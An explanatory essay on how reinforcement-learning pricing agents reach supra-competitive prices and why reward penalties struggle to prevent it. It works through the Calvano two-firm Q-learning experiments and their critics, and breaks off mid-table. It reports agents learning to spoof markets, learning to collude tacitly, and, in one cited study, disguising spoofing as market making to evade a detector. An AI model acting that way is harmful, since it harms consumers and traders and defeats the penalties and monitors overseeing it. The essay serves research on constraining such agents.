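# Tacit collusion between learning algorithms and the limits of reward penalties

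## What tacit collusion is and what a reward penalty can express

Tacit collusion occurs when rival firms keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. Economists long studied it as something human managers might do in markets with few sellers. It now concerns artificial intelligence researchers too, because many firms leave pricing to software, and some of that software learns by trial and error. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) found in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that simple learning programs in a simulated market learned to charge high prices without being told to and with no means of communicating. Trading programs on financial markets learn in much the same way and raise a similar worry.

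A designer can try to stop a learning program from doing something by making it less rewarding or by making it impossible. Both methods have had some success against fake orders on stock markets. Tacit collusion is harder to prevent because of how these programs learn and what collusion consists of.

### Agents that learn from reward

A reinforcement learning agent observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. A pricing agent might observe last week's prices, choose this week's price and receive the week's profit. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. With a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on has the value

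r₀ + δr₁ + δ²r₂ + …

At δ = 0 only the next reward matters, while at δ = 0.95 a reward twenty rounds away still carries more than a third of its full weight. The designer's other wishes influence training only if they affect the reward or the available actions. If a manipulative action earns more reward, training makes it more frequent, even if the agent has no concept of manipulation.

A reward penalty is an amount that the designer subtracts from the reward when the agent does something unwanted. The agent then receives r − λv, where v measures the violation and λ is its weight. A hard constraint is a limit on actions that the agent cannot cross, whatever the reward. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026) compares the two in the control of heating and cooling systems. Under the penalty, the agent earns less when it misses a service requirement.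 Under the constraint, before each action takes effect, the system moves it into the set of actions that a model predicts will meet the requirement. The paper also tests an adjustable penalty, whose weight rises during training for as long as the average violation exceeds a chosen threshold. This controls the average violation but can still allow individual violations.

An agent can still break a rule and accept the penalty. If a risky action brings a gain of 1 and leads to a violation one time in a thousand, the penalty for a violation has to exceed 1,000 to outweigh the gain on average. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, uses a small example to argue that a finite penalty cannot in general both guarantee a hard limit and preserve the original objective. A penalty large enough to dominate everything else also makes the reward signal numerically difficult to learn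 from.

There may be no penalty weight that works, however long a designer spends tuning it. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example from optimisation. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some level ε between 0 and 1. The solution is the point where sin x equals ε. Replacing the limit with a penalty means minimising cos x + c·sin x. Any weight c below 1 then leads to x = π/2, which violates the limit, and any weight above 1 leads to x = 0, which keeps sin x lower than the limit requires, so no fixed weight leads to the solution. This failure depends on the curvature of the problem. For well-behaved (convex) problems, a correct weight does exist, though the designer still has to find it. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit soft preferences, and criticise their use for requirements that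 are not negotiable.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that for some tasks, no standard reward function, meaning one that depends only on the present situation and action, produces the behaviour the designer wants. This is true even with a single agent, so if a reward could not express a ban on collusion, that alone would not show that the presence of several agents was the cause.

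### Spoofing and the traces it leaves

Spoofing means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel. The federal appeals court opinion *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Judge Ripple, 2017) gives the example of a trader who wants to buy corn futures at $3.00 a bushel when the market price is $3.05. The trader places a small buy order at $3.00 and then large sell orders at $3.04, $3.03 and so on. Other traders see what looks like a glut, the price falls, and someone fills the small order. The trader cancels the large orders within milliseconds.

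Michael Coscia commissioned software that placed spoof orders on commodity exchanges in 2011, and an appeals court upheld his conviction. American law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel, and the programmer gave direct evidence of that intent when he testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act like a decoy. Coscia's trading records were also evidence of intent. On one exchange he placed 24,814 large orders in about ten weeks and traded on 0.5% of them, compared with about 52% of his small orders. His average order was about 16 times the size of his average filled order. For other traders the ratio was between 0.91 and 2.64.

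An investigator could calculate all of Coscia's figures from his own order record, using other traders only for comparison. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, turned the same idea into a reward penalty. Byrd first trained a recogniser on a simulated stock market. It took a trader's last 20 order actions, each labelled as an order or a cancellation and as buying or selling, and returned a score between 0 and 1 for how much the sequence resembled spoofing. Byrd then trained a trading agent solely to make a profit, using Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each action in each situation and updates it from experience. The agent learned to spoof without guidance, with an average recogniser score of 0.755 and a mean profit of about $62,000 per simulated day.

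For the penalised agent, Byrd multiplied the reward from each profitable sale by one minus the recogniser's score, so the agent lost a larger share of the profit the more its trading resembled spoofing. The average score fell to 0.072 and the profit to about $20,000. Another agent had a hard constraint. It could only buy at the going price, sell or do nothing, and could not cancel orders. Its score was zero to three decimal places and its profit was about $400.

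The penalised agent may have kept some form of manipulation that the recogniser scored as harmless. It earned almost fifty times as much as the agent that could not cancel orders, and the simulated high-frequency traders, the main victims of spoofing in this market, still lost about $86,000 on average, compared with about $1,800 when the agent had no cancel action. Byrd concedes that the method can inhibit only what the recogniser detects. Evasion is a realistic possibility, since *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes an earlier study in which a model learned to spoof a simulated market and to make its spoofing look like legitimate market making, which means standing ready to buy and sell. A better recogniser would remedy this, and it could still work from the order history of one trader.

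### Collusion and its two benchmarks

In explicit collusion, two or more parties communicate and agree to restrain competition. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) gives the example of two widget merchants who meet to discuss raising their prices together. Collusion is tacit if the merchants never meet, but each watches the other's price and neither cuts their own, and customers may then pay just as much as under explicit collusion. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) remark that "tacit coordination" would be a better term for lawyers, because the conduct need not be collusion in the legal sense. Current legal theory focuses on explicit agreements, as *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out.

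The competitive price is the price at which no firm can gain in a single round by changing only its own price. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, and *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (Hartline, 2026) describes the economics literature as unambiguous on the definition. The competitive price can be well above cost when customers see the products as different. The monopoly price maximises the firms' joint profit, so it is the price a single owner of both firms would choose. Any price above the competitive price is supra-competitive, whatever its cause.

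Researchers disagree about what else collusion requires. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) applies the term "algorithmic collusion" to any supra-competitive outcome. Calvano and colleagues require a reward-punishment scheme, in which rivals keep prices high because retaliation would make undercutting unprofitable. If one seller sets a high price and the other merely responds as profitably as possible, the outcome is non-competitive, but Hartline would not call it collusion because only one seller has departed from competitive behaviour.

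### A market with two firms

The market that Calvano and colleagues simulated has since become the standard benchmark for research on pricing algorithms, according to *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026). Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. Each customer buys from one firm or from neither. When the firms charge p₁ and p₂, the first firm's share of all customers is

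q₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / [e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1]

and its profit per customer in the market is (p₁ − 1)q₁. The 2 stands for the quality of the product, the 4 for how readily customers switch between products when prices differ, and the final 1 for the option of buying nothing. The second firm's share follows the same formula with the prices exchanged. Three pairs of prices matter most:

| Situation | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
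|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both charge the competitive price | 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Firm 1 undercuts | 1.66 | 1.925 | 0.412 | 0.201 |

In a single round, either firm can gain by undercutting the monopoly price. If firm 2 charges the monopoly price of 1.925, firm 1 does best by charging about 1.66. Its margin on each sale drops from 0.925 to 0.66, but its share of customers rises from 36% to 62%, partly because it takes customers from firm 2 and partly because fewer people go without. Cutting to 1.473 would earn firm 1 0.368, which is more than the 0.337 it earns at the monopoly price but less than it earns from the smaller cut. Neither firm can gain by changing its price only when both charge 1.473, and each then earns about a third less than if both charged the monopoly price.

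### What repetition changes

Firms usually meet again, and then today's price can affect what a rival charges tomorrow. Suppose each firm charges 1.925 for as long as both have done so, and charges 1.473 forever once either has undercut. Economists call this a grim trigger strategy. A firm that keeps to the high price earns 0.337 in every round, which has a present value of 0.337/(1 − δ). A firm that undercuts earns 0.412 once and 0.223 in every later round, worth 0.412 + 0.223δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that keeping to the high price is better when

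0.337 > 0.412(1 − δ) + 0.223δ

which rearranges to

δ > (0.412 − 0.337) / (0.412 − 0.223)

or about 0.39, if one calculates with the unrounded profits. Calvano and colleagues put the threshold at about 40%. Their main experiments used δ = 0.95, far above it. At that value the high price is worth 6.75 to each firm and undercutting only 4.65.

The threshold is easy to meet in practice. Ivaldi and colleagues explain that a firm that can borrow freely at interest rate R and faces no risk has a discount factor of 1/(1 + R) per round. Its discount factor would fall below 0.39 only if the interest rate between one pricing decision and the next exceeded 150%. Software that changes prices every day or hour has a discount factor very close to 1.

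The threshold varies by market. When the products are identical, a firm that undercuts its rivals even slightly captures every customer, and Ivaldi and colleagues derive a threshold of 1/2 for two firms, 2/3 for three and 1 − 1/n for n. More rivals make collusion harder because a firm that undercuts them gives up a smaller share of the high profits and gains more of the market.

Firms must also be willing to carry out the retaliation they threaten. The grim trigger meets this condition because once a rival has moved to 1.473 permanently, charging 1.473 is the most profitable reply. Other threats, such as a temporary price war, may also work. A high discount factor does not guarantee collusion. Two firms that charge 1.473 in every round, regardless of what happened earlier, are also in equilibrium, and Ivaldi and colleagues admit that theory is little help in predicting which equilibrium an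 industry will reach. This is one reason economists began to run experiments with learning programs.

The arithmetic also shows why collusion is hard to target with a penalty. Firm 1 doesn't undercut because of how firm 2 would respond, and as long as nobody undercuts, that response never occurs. Coscia's order record contained the spoofing itself, but while collusion is running smoothly, a firm's price record may contain only high prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, who examined pairs of simulated sellers that had learned together, wrote of "a property only the pair has" (*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, 2026).

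A designer computes a reward penalty from one agent's actions and observations, which include its own prices and sales and perhaps its rivals' past prices. Collusion, at least in the sense that requires retaliation, is a relation between several agents' policies. The question is whether a penalty on one agent's reward, or a limit on its actions, can target that relation directly, or whether something the agent can observe, such as its own price level, is a good enough proxy.

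## Q-learning sellers in a simulated two-firm market

Theory does not determine which prices patient firms will reach, so Calvano and colleagues ran an experiment to see what prices programs reach when they learn only by trial and error. Learning programs had charged high prices in earlier simulations, but some of them had no memory and gave no weight to the future. A threat of retaliation could not have kept those programs' prices high, and they may simply have learned badly. Calvano and colleagues therefore examined the sellers' policies as well as their prices.

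### The sellers and their price list

The sellers competed in the two-firm market described earlier, with the same costs and demand formula. The final 1 in that formula is the value of e^(4a₀) when a₀, the appeal of buying nothing, is 0. Calvano and colleagues set a₀ to 0 in the main experiments and varied it in later ones.

Q-learning needs a finite list of actions, so each seller had 15 evenly spaced prices to choose from: 1.43, 1.47, 1.51, 1.54, 1.58, 1.62, 1.66, 1.70, 1.74, 1.78, 1.82, 1.85, 1.89, 1.93 and 1.97. The list runs from slightly below the competitive price of 1.473 to slightly above the monopoly price of 1.925, and contains neither exactly.

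Each seller's memory covered only the previous round, so its situation was the pair of prices that it and its rival had charged in that round. With 15 possible prices per seller, there were 15 × 15 = 225 situations. A seller's table had one cell for each price in each situation, or 3,375 cells in total. Each cell started at the long-run profit that the price would bring if the rival chose its prices at random.

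Calvano and colleagues measured results by the profit gain,

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

where the competitive profit is 0.223 per firm and the monopoly profit 0.337. If both firms charge 1.78, each earns 0.323 and the profit gain is about 88%. The collusion index, which applies the same scale to prices, is only about 68% at that point, because profit rises quickly as prices leave the competitive level and hardly at all as they approach the monopoly level. The price list also affects the measure. If both sellers charge 1.51, the nearest price above the competitive one, the profit gain is already about 12%.

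### One update by hand

After each round a seller changes one cell of its table, the one for the situation it was in and the price it charged:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, ·)]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- s is the situation, meaning the previous round's two prices, and p is the price the seller has just charged.
- Q(s, p) is the seller's estimate of the long-run value of charging p in situation s.
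- π is the profit it has just earned, and is the whole of the reward.
- s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, ·) is the highest value in the table for any price in that situation.
- δ is the discount factor, 0.95 in the main experiments.
- α is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, it was 0.15.

Suppose both sellers charged 1.78 last round. Seller 1's table puts the value of staying at 1.78 at 6.46, which is what 0.323 a round is worth if it continues forever, and the value of cutting to 1.62 at 6.50. Seller 1 therefore cuts to 1.62. Seller 2 stays at 1.78 for this round, and seller 1 earns 0.355. The new situation is (1.62, 1.78), and the highest value seller 1 has for that situation is 6.20, because seller 2 has usually responded to such cuts by lowering its own price. The table values are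 invented for this example, but the profits follow from the demand formula. The new estimate for the cut is

0.85 × 6.50 + 0.15 × (0.355 + 0.95 × 6.20) = 6.462

A second identical experience would lower it to 6.429. Staying at 1.78 would then have the higher value, and seller 1 would stop cutting.

If seller 2 instead charges 1.78 whatever seller 1 does, seller 1 can earn 0.355 in every round, so the highest value for the next situation is about 7.10. The same calculation then raises the estimate for the cut from 6.50 to 6.59, which gives seller 1 even more reason to continue. The reward from the cut is 0.355 in both cases, and the estimates move in opposite directions only because seller 2's policy changes the value of the next situation.

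A reward penalty would change π, which in the experiment was only the seller's own profit for the round, (p₁ − 1)q₁. It included no share of the rival's profit, no bonus for high or stable prices and no term for retaliation, so someone who inspected the reward would have found only the ordinary aim of a business. The sellers also started with no knowledge of the market.

Sellers also need to try prices that look unattractive, or they would never correct a wrong estimate. In round t, each seller ignored its table and chose a price at random with probability e^(−βt). At the closely studied setting, β was 0.000004, so the probability of a random price was about 67% after 100,000 rounds, 14% after 500,000 and 2% after a million. Through random choice alone, a seller visited each cell of its table about 20 times.

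### Prices after training

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of α and β. A session ended once neither seller's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 rounds in a row. Two Q-learning programs that are adapting to each other may never settle, so the researchers also limited each session to a billion rounds. Nearly all the sessions settled before that limit, taking about 400,000 rounds when the sellers explored little and several million when they explored a lot.

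The average profit gain was between 70% and 90% across the whole range of settings, so the result does not depend on a lucky choice of α and β. It was 85% at the setting studied in detail. Prices were usually somewhat below the monopoly level and well above the competitive one.

The sellers reached this outcome in several ways. In 28% of sessions both settled on the same constant price, and in 37% each kept to a different constant price. In another 24% they alternated between two pairs of prices, and in the remaining 12% they followed a longer cycle. Profit gains were similar across the groups, though somewhat lower for the longer cycles. Identical programs in identical positions could thus learn quite different pricing patterns, depending on chance in their early experiments.

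High prices could still be a mistake, as in some of the earlier simulations. To check, Calvano and colleagues held one seller's final policy fixed and calculated the other's best response. In about half the sessions (50.5%), both sellers were playing best responses in the situations that actually occurred, so the outcome was a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In the rest, at least one seller could have done better, but usually only slightly. Averaged over all sessions, sellers earned 0.2% less than the highest long-run profit they could have attained. Many sellers fell short because the ideal price lay between two prices on the list and they had picked the wrong one.

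The two policies were almost never best responses to each other in all 225 situations, and they were less reliable in situations that the sellers did not normally reach. This affects how to interpret the result, because a threat of retaliation concerns what a seller would do in those unusual situations.

### The forced price cut

To see what would happen if one seller undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues waited until a session had settled and then forced one program to cut its price for a single round, choosing the cut that would earn it the most in that round. The rival kept following its learned policy, and the first program returned to its own policy in the next round.

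Suppose the sellers had settled at 1.78, the most common price among sessions in which both charged the same amount. The most profitable one-round cut is to 1.62. According to Calvano and colleagues' detailed results, the rival then lowered its price by about 13% on average, to around 1.54. The seller that had made the cut also lowered its price further, to about 1.56. Both prices then rose, reaching their old level about six rounds after the cut. The undercutting seller earned more in the round of the cut but less in the following rounds, and its discounted profit fell by about 3% overall.

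Most price cuts had a similar result. Calvano and colleagues write in the article that the response made the cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, but their online appendix gives 93.6%. A cut that lasted five rounds produced much the same pattern.

Calvano and colleagues interpret this as a reward-punishment scheme. Their best evidence is the response to small price cuts. When one seller went from 1.78 to only 1.74, the rival still dropped to about 1.54, and the first seller cut its price again. Prices first fell well below 1.74, whereas they would be expected to rise from there if the two policies merely drifted back to their resting point after any disturbance. The first seller also made its second cut while the rival's last price was still high, which it would have had little reason to do unless its table already reflected the coming fall in the rival's price. Across the settings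 for α and β, larger price cuts by the rival were also correlated with higher profit gains (0.76).

Calvano and colleagues never observed a grim trigger, a strategy of never returning to high prices after a rival undercuts. They suggest this is because sellers that try random prices during training will sooner or later undercut each other by accident, and a pair using grim triggers would then be stuck at low prices until further accidents released it. In 92% of sessions, the learned policies eventually led back to the sellers' usual high prices from every one of the 225 possible situations.

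The price drop and recovery are easy to reproduce. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs on the same market, and in 98% of them both prices returned to their earlier pattern after a forced cut. They dispute that this shows a working threat, and some of the original figures also give reason to doubt it. The size of the rival's response hardly depended on the size of the cut. A drop from 1.78 to 1.74 brought the same 13% reduction as a drop to 1.43. The original test also covered only cuts that the researchers imposed, most of which lasted one round.

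### Short-sighted sellers and sellers without memory

If retaliation keeps prices high, prices should fall when retaliation is impossible or when sellers give it no weight. Calvano and colleagues tested both cases.

As the researchers lowered δ from 0.95, so that sellers cared less about later rounds, the profit gain fell smoothly, reaching 16% at δ = 0.35. That is close to the 12% gain when both sellers price at 1.51. It also fits the theory reasonably well, since 0.35 is just below the grim-trigger threshold of about 0.39.

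As δ fell below 0.35, the profit gain rose slightly again, contrary to theory. Calvano and colleagues suspect a side effect of the update rule. When δ is high, a cell contains the value of many future rounds, so one round's profit changes it by a small proportion. When δ is low, the cell contains little more than the current profit, so each new experience changes it a lot, and the estimates fluctuate while the rival is still trying random prices. If this explanation is right, part of the small profit gain among short-sighted sellers comes from poor learning.

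Sellers without memory cannot retaliate, because they have no record of a rival's price cut. Their tables had 15 cells, one for each price, and Calvano and colleagues could train them in about 5,000 rounds. The average profit gain was 18.5%, and the sellers reached an exact equilibrium in just over a quarter of sessions. In the others, a seller could have improved its result by less than 2%.

Every seller in these experiments had the same reward, its own profit. Sellers charged close to the competitive price when they lacked memory or foresight, and much more when they had both. Memory and foresight are therefore possible targets for a remedy, but an inspector could not have predicted from the reward formula alone which sellers would charge high prices.

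### More firms, unequal firms and unstable markets

Real markets are more complicated than two identical firms with constant demand. The table shows how several complications affected the profit gain, and how often a seller lost money when forced to cut its price for one round.

| Market | Profit gain | Sessions in which the cut lost money |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two identical firms | 85% | 94% |
| Three firms | 64% | 88% |
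| Four firms | 56% | 90% |
| Two firms, one with a better product (quality 2.5 instead of 2) | 76% | 93% |
| Random demand, moderate swings (a₀ of −0.15, 0 or 0.15) | 80% | 88% |
| Random demand, larger swings (a₀ of −0.25, 0 or 0.25) | 70% | 84% |
| Two firms, with a third entering and leaving at random | 57–58% | 43–45% |

The profit gain fell with more firms, as theory predicts, but part of the drop may be due to weaker learning. With three firms a seller's table has about 50,000 cells, and with four it has more than 750,000, but the sellers explored no more than before. When Calvano and colleagues gave three sellers more exploration and a lower learning rate, the profit gain rose from 64% to 75%. Retaliation also lasted longer in larger groups, averaging about 6 rounds with two firms, 12 with three and 18 with four.

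It is unclear how the programs compare with people. Calvano and colleagues cite a survey of early laboratory experiments in which human sellers often colluded tacitly in pairs, rarely in groups of three and almost never in larger groups. In some later experiments, though, groups of three or four people coordinated about as well as the programs.

Economists usually expect differences between firms to hinder collusion, because the firms must agree on how to share the profits as well as on a general price level. When Calvano and colleagues cut one firm's cost from 1 to 0.5, the profit gain fell only to 76%. Some of that loss came from the lack of side payments rather than a failure to coordinate. Maximizing joint profit would require the lower-cost firm to take much more of the market, and the programs had no way to compensate the other firm. The sellers settled on prices that gave the less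 efficient firm a disproportionate share of the gain.

Unpredictable demand had a modest effect, even though the sellers could not observe current demand before setting prices. A larger price list also reduced profits, but the gain was still 70% when sellers had 100 prices to choose from.

Punishment explains high prices least well in the market where one firm comes and goes. A forced price cut was profitable in more than half of the sessions, yet average profits stayed more than halfway from the competitive level to the monopoly level. In many of those sessions, the rival's response to a single cut cannot have made high prices worthwhile. Calvano and colleagues attribute the weaker retaliation to the larger Q-table and the added uncertainty. A regulator may therefore see prices remain high where the forced-cut test finds no effective punishment.

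Calvano and colleagues changed one feature of the market at a time and did not study lasting shocks to a single firm's costs or demand. Such shocks would make it hard for a seller to tell whether a rival had cut its price because its costs had fallen or because it was trying to take the seller's customers, and therefore whether to retaliate.

### Sellers that take turns

The timing of price changes also matters. In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2018) simulated two Q-learning sellers that set prices in turn, so each could respond to its rival's current price. Their products were identical, production cost nothing, and the cheaper seller served the whole market. As in the simultaneous market, each program's only reward was its own profit.

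With seven possible prices, 667 of 1,000 runs ended in an equilibrium with profits above the competitive benchmark, and in 241 of them the sellers had found the monopoly price. Klein repeated the forced-cut test on those 241 pairs. The cut started a price war that cost the first seller more than it had gained, and after a few rounds the sellers returned to the monopoly price.

With 25 possible prices, almost no runs ended in equilibrium. The sellers typically undercut each other by small steps until one of them jumped back to a high price and the decline began again. The same seller made the jump every time, and its rival profited from waiting. Average profits remained above the benchmark despite the change of market, but prices were no longer steady, so a monitor that looked only for steady high prices would have missed these sellers.

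Klein also needed a different competitive benchmark. When sellers take turns, a constant price at or just above cost is not a convincing prediction for patient firms, because each can gain by raising its price and waiting for the other to follow. Klein therefore used the most competitive price cycle that theory allows. With seven prices, this cycle gives each firm an average profit of about 0.061 per round, compared with 0.125 under monopoly. A penalty on anything above the competitive level would have to account for when firms can change their prices, as well as for costs and demand, because the competitive level depends on all three.

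### How long the learning takes

Calvano and colleagues' main caveat about their results is how long the sellers took to learn. At the midpoint of their settings, a session took 850,000 rounds on average, which would be 97 years with one price change an hour, or about eight years with one every five minutes. They knowingly chose a slow method, Q-learning, because it has few parameters and each has a clear economic meaning.

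Calvano and colleagues give two reasons not to dismiss the result. Profits began to rise well before the policies settled, so firms might see some of the effect much earlier. Firms could also train their programs in a simulation before using them in a market. To test how much of that training would carry over, the researchers paired sellers from different sessions and let them keep learning without random experiments. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. Experience with one rival was of little immediate use against another, but it seems to have helped the sellers learn faster.

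Learning might take far less calendar time in financial markets, where traders can interact millions of times within days or even hours. Calvano and colleagues warn that their model does not apply to such markets as it stands, because supply and demand work differently there and individual traders usually have less power over prices.

Newer learning methods have shortened the process. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) explains that Q-learning is slow partly because each experience changes only one cell of a seller's table, and partly because a seller cannot learn to collude with a rival that still chooses most of its prices at random. Frick used the same two-firm market but replaced the tables with neural networks, which apply what they learn about one price to similar prices. These sellers could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds, or about six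 years of hourly pricing.

The faster method was also less dependable. Over 100 runs, the average profit gain was about 30%, less than the roughly 40% that two sellers would achieve by choosing prices at random. The average alone is poor evidence of collusion. Forced price cuts provide better evidence. Of those Frick tested, 36% lost money for the undercutting seller, and most of the others brought it a long-run gain of no more than 1%.

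Frick also tried a different neural-network method, proximal policy optimisation. Those sellers passed a profit gain of 80% in around 5,000 rounds, or seven months if prices changed hourly. They charged high prices whatever their rival did and had not learned to retaliate.

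## High prices without a working threat

Calvano and colleagues interpreted the response to a forced price cut as retaliation, which would make the high prices collusive in the narrower sense. Some of their own results fit this interpretation badly, such as the high profits in the market where a third firm came and went. Later researchers have tested the interpretation directly on the same kind of seller. Others have found high prices among programs that receive no information about rivals' prices and so cannot retaliate.

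### A price rise brings the same response as a cut

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained their 1,024 pairs on the original two-firm market, with the same 15 prices, for two million rounds per pair. They then switched off learning and random experiments, so the tests measured only what training had produced.

The sellers still charged high prices, with an average collusion index of 0.668, which corresponds to a price of about 1.775. The original test gave much the same result as before. A seller forced to undercut for a single round gained 0.035 at first and then lost 0.208 in discounted later profit. The price cut lost money overall in 92% of pairs.

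Next they forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level for a round. This brings the rival more customers, so a rule meant only to deter undercutting would give it no reason to cut its price. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs the rival cut its price anyway, to about 1.51, and prices then recovered as they had after an undercut. Epivent and Lambin had already found price wars after price rises in the same market. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that in one of those earlier experiments, with a lower price list, sellers cut their prices even after a rise towards the competitive price.

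This result alone does not rule out punishment. In the theory of repeated games, sellers may punish any departure from the expected price, including an increase, although Epivent and Lambin note that nothing similar has been recorded in human collusion. The way prices return to high levels is stronger evidence. With two fixed policies and 225 possible situations, each situation leads to exactly one next situation, so prices must eventually settle or repeat. The researchers followed prices from every situation and found that in 914 pairs, all 225 led to the same final price or cycle. Prices in these pairs will recover from a cut, a rise or a random change, so their recovery is not evidence that either seller's policy specifically targets undercutting.

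To see how much of this came from training, the researchers repeated the test with tables of random numbers. Prices returned to their old level in 70% of those trials, after about 14 rounds, compared with 99% and about 5 rounds for trained pairs. Training had given the pairs a strong tendency to return to particular high prices, and they did so in the same way whatever had disturbed those prices.

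Each trained seller also faced a programmed rival that started at a high price and followed a grim trigger. Within four rounds, 77% of the sellers undercut this rival and permanently lost the high price. The test is harsh because a seller with a fixed policy cannot learn about a new opponent, but a seller with a general rule for sustaining high prices should have done better. The sellers' tables were large enough to hold a punishment rule, since the researchers wrote a temporary one and a permanent one into tables of the same size and both worked as intended.

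### The most profitable way to deviate

A seller can exploit a rival in many ways besides cutting its price once and then returning to its old policy. Den Boer and colleagues had argued that a proper test must check every deviation open to a seller. They had also shown that policies that are neither in equilibrium nor built on punishment can produce the familiar pattern, in which the rival responds with a price cut, prices recover and the deviation is unprofitable. They could check every deviation by enumeration when each seller had two prices, but with 15 prices there are far too many deviations to enumerate.

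Lopes de Moraes and De Losso avoided the enumeration by holding one seller's policy fixed and calculating the other's best response with dynamic programming. This method finds the long-run value of every situation and the best price to charge in it, given how the rival will respond. Switching to the best response would have raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already playing a best response, and only one pair had both sellers doing so. The rivals' responses made a simple price cut unprofitable, but a longer pricing plan would still have raised profit substantially.

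The sellers had not found such plans because they experimented less and less as training went on. Once they spent nearly all their time around their usual prices, the table entries for other situations kept their starting values or reflected only a few visits, so a profitable plan that ran through those situations would have looked no better than any other. If this explanation is right, a longer price list should also weaken coordination, because the same number of experiments has to cover more situations. With training held at two million rounds, the average collusion index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.24 with 100.

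The 17.5% figure is hard to reconcile with the average shortfall of only 0.2% that Calvano and colleagues found. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier figure measures only what a seller would gain by changing one price in a situation that normally occurs and then returning to its learned policy. A seller could gain little from such a change and still miss a more profitable plan that leads into unusual situations and stays there. This explanation depends on their reading of the earlier procedure. If that calculation already allowed for such plans, as a comparison with a full best response would, the results conflict and need another explanation, perhaps a difference in training.

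The 2026 pairs all stopped training after two million rounds and restarted from random prices every 10,000 rounds, whereas the original sessions ran without a break until both policies had settled. The researchers therefore trained five more pairs under the original stopping rule. A single price cut was unprofitable in all five, but the best response still brought an average gain of 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to estimate the gain precisely, but the drop from 17.5% suggests that part of the earlier gain came from the shorter training.

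Both percentages also hold only if the rival never changes its policy. A firm that kept losing customers would presumably retrain its program, so the plan would probably earn less in a real market than calculated.

### Partners and strangers

If a seller has learned a rule for keeping prices high, it should be able to use that rule against other sellers with the same training. Calvano and colleagues paired sellers from different sessions but let them continue learning, which mixes what a seller had already learned with what it learned after being paired.

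Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, tested trained sellers with learning switched off. They used the same form of demand with a list of 20 prices and trained sellers at eight cost levels. With their training partners, the sellers reached average profit gains (which the paper calls a collusion index) between 70% and 87%. When the researchers paired them with sellers from other sessions that differed only in their random numbers, profits fell to about the competitive level and stayed there even after prices settled again. Profits recovered only if the sellers resumed learning, and that took so long that the researchers doubt a firm could afford it.

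Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting, meaning that each policy was fitted too closely to one opponent. Pairs that had settled on identical high prices could respond quite differently to the same price cut, but this difference did not show as long as neither algorithm deviated. Two algorithms that did not train together start outside each other's usual pattern, and their policies may never lead them back to a high price.

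Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test on the original 15 prices with 2,000 random matches. The collusion index fell from 0.669 between partners to 0.134 between strangers, and prices were below the competitive level in 7.4% of the matches. The index was about as low, at 0.138, between strangers whose original pairs had settled on the same price, so disagreement over which high price to charge cannot be the cause of the fall.

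Another result from Eschenbaum and colleagues limits how far this generalises. They trained sellers that could observe their own last price but not their rival's. At the higher cost levels, these sellers also reached high profits, and they kept them when matched with sellers they had not trained against. Their policies were simpler and less tailored to one opponent. The researchers worry that competing firms might reach robustly high prices by adopting similar designs, even if each trained its program alone. Because these sellers could not see a rival's price, they could not answer a price cut with one of their own, so the threat of retaliation did not keep their prices high.

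### How learning errors can keep prices high

High prices can also come from the way sellers estimate their profits. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) describes a mechanism called spontaneous coupling, in which errors in these estimates keep two independently learning sellers in step. The mechanism works even if the sellers have no memory of past prices and give no weight to future profits.

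In a simplified version of the two-firm market, each seller can charge only the monopoly price of 1.925 or the competitive price of 1.473. Each earns 0.337 if both charge the monopoly price and 0.223 if both charge the competitive price. If they charge different prices, the seller with the lower price earns 0.368 and the other earns 0.118. Each seller therefore earns more by charging the competitive price, whatever its rival does.

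Suppose each seller keeps one estimate for each price. After each round, it updates only the estimate for the price it just charged, moving it 15% of the way towards the profit it earned. It then charges the price with the higher estimate. The starting values below are invented, and seller 1 tries the low price by chance in round 1.

| Round | Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's estimates (high / low) | Seller 2's estimates (high / low) |
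|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Start | – | – | 0.337 / 0.335 | 0.337 / 0.335 |
| 1 | Low, by chance | High | 0.337 / 0.340 | 0.304 / 0.335 |
| 2 | Low | Low | 0.337 / 0.322 | 0.304 / 0.318 |
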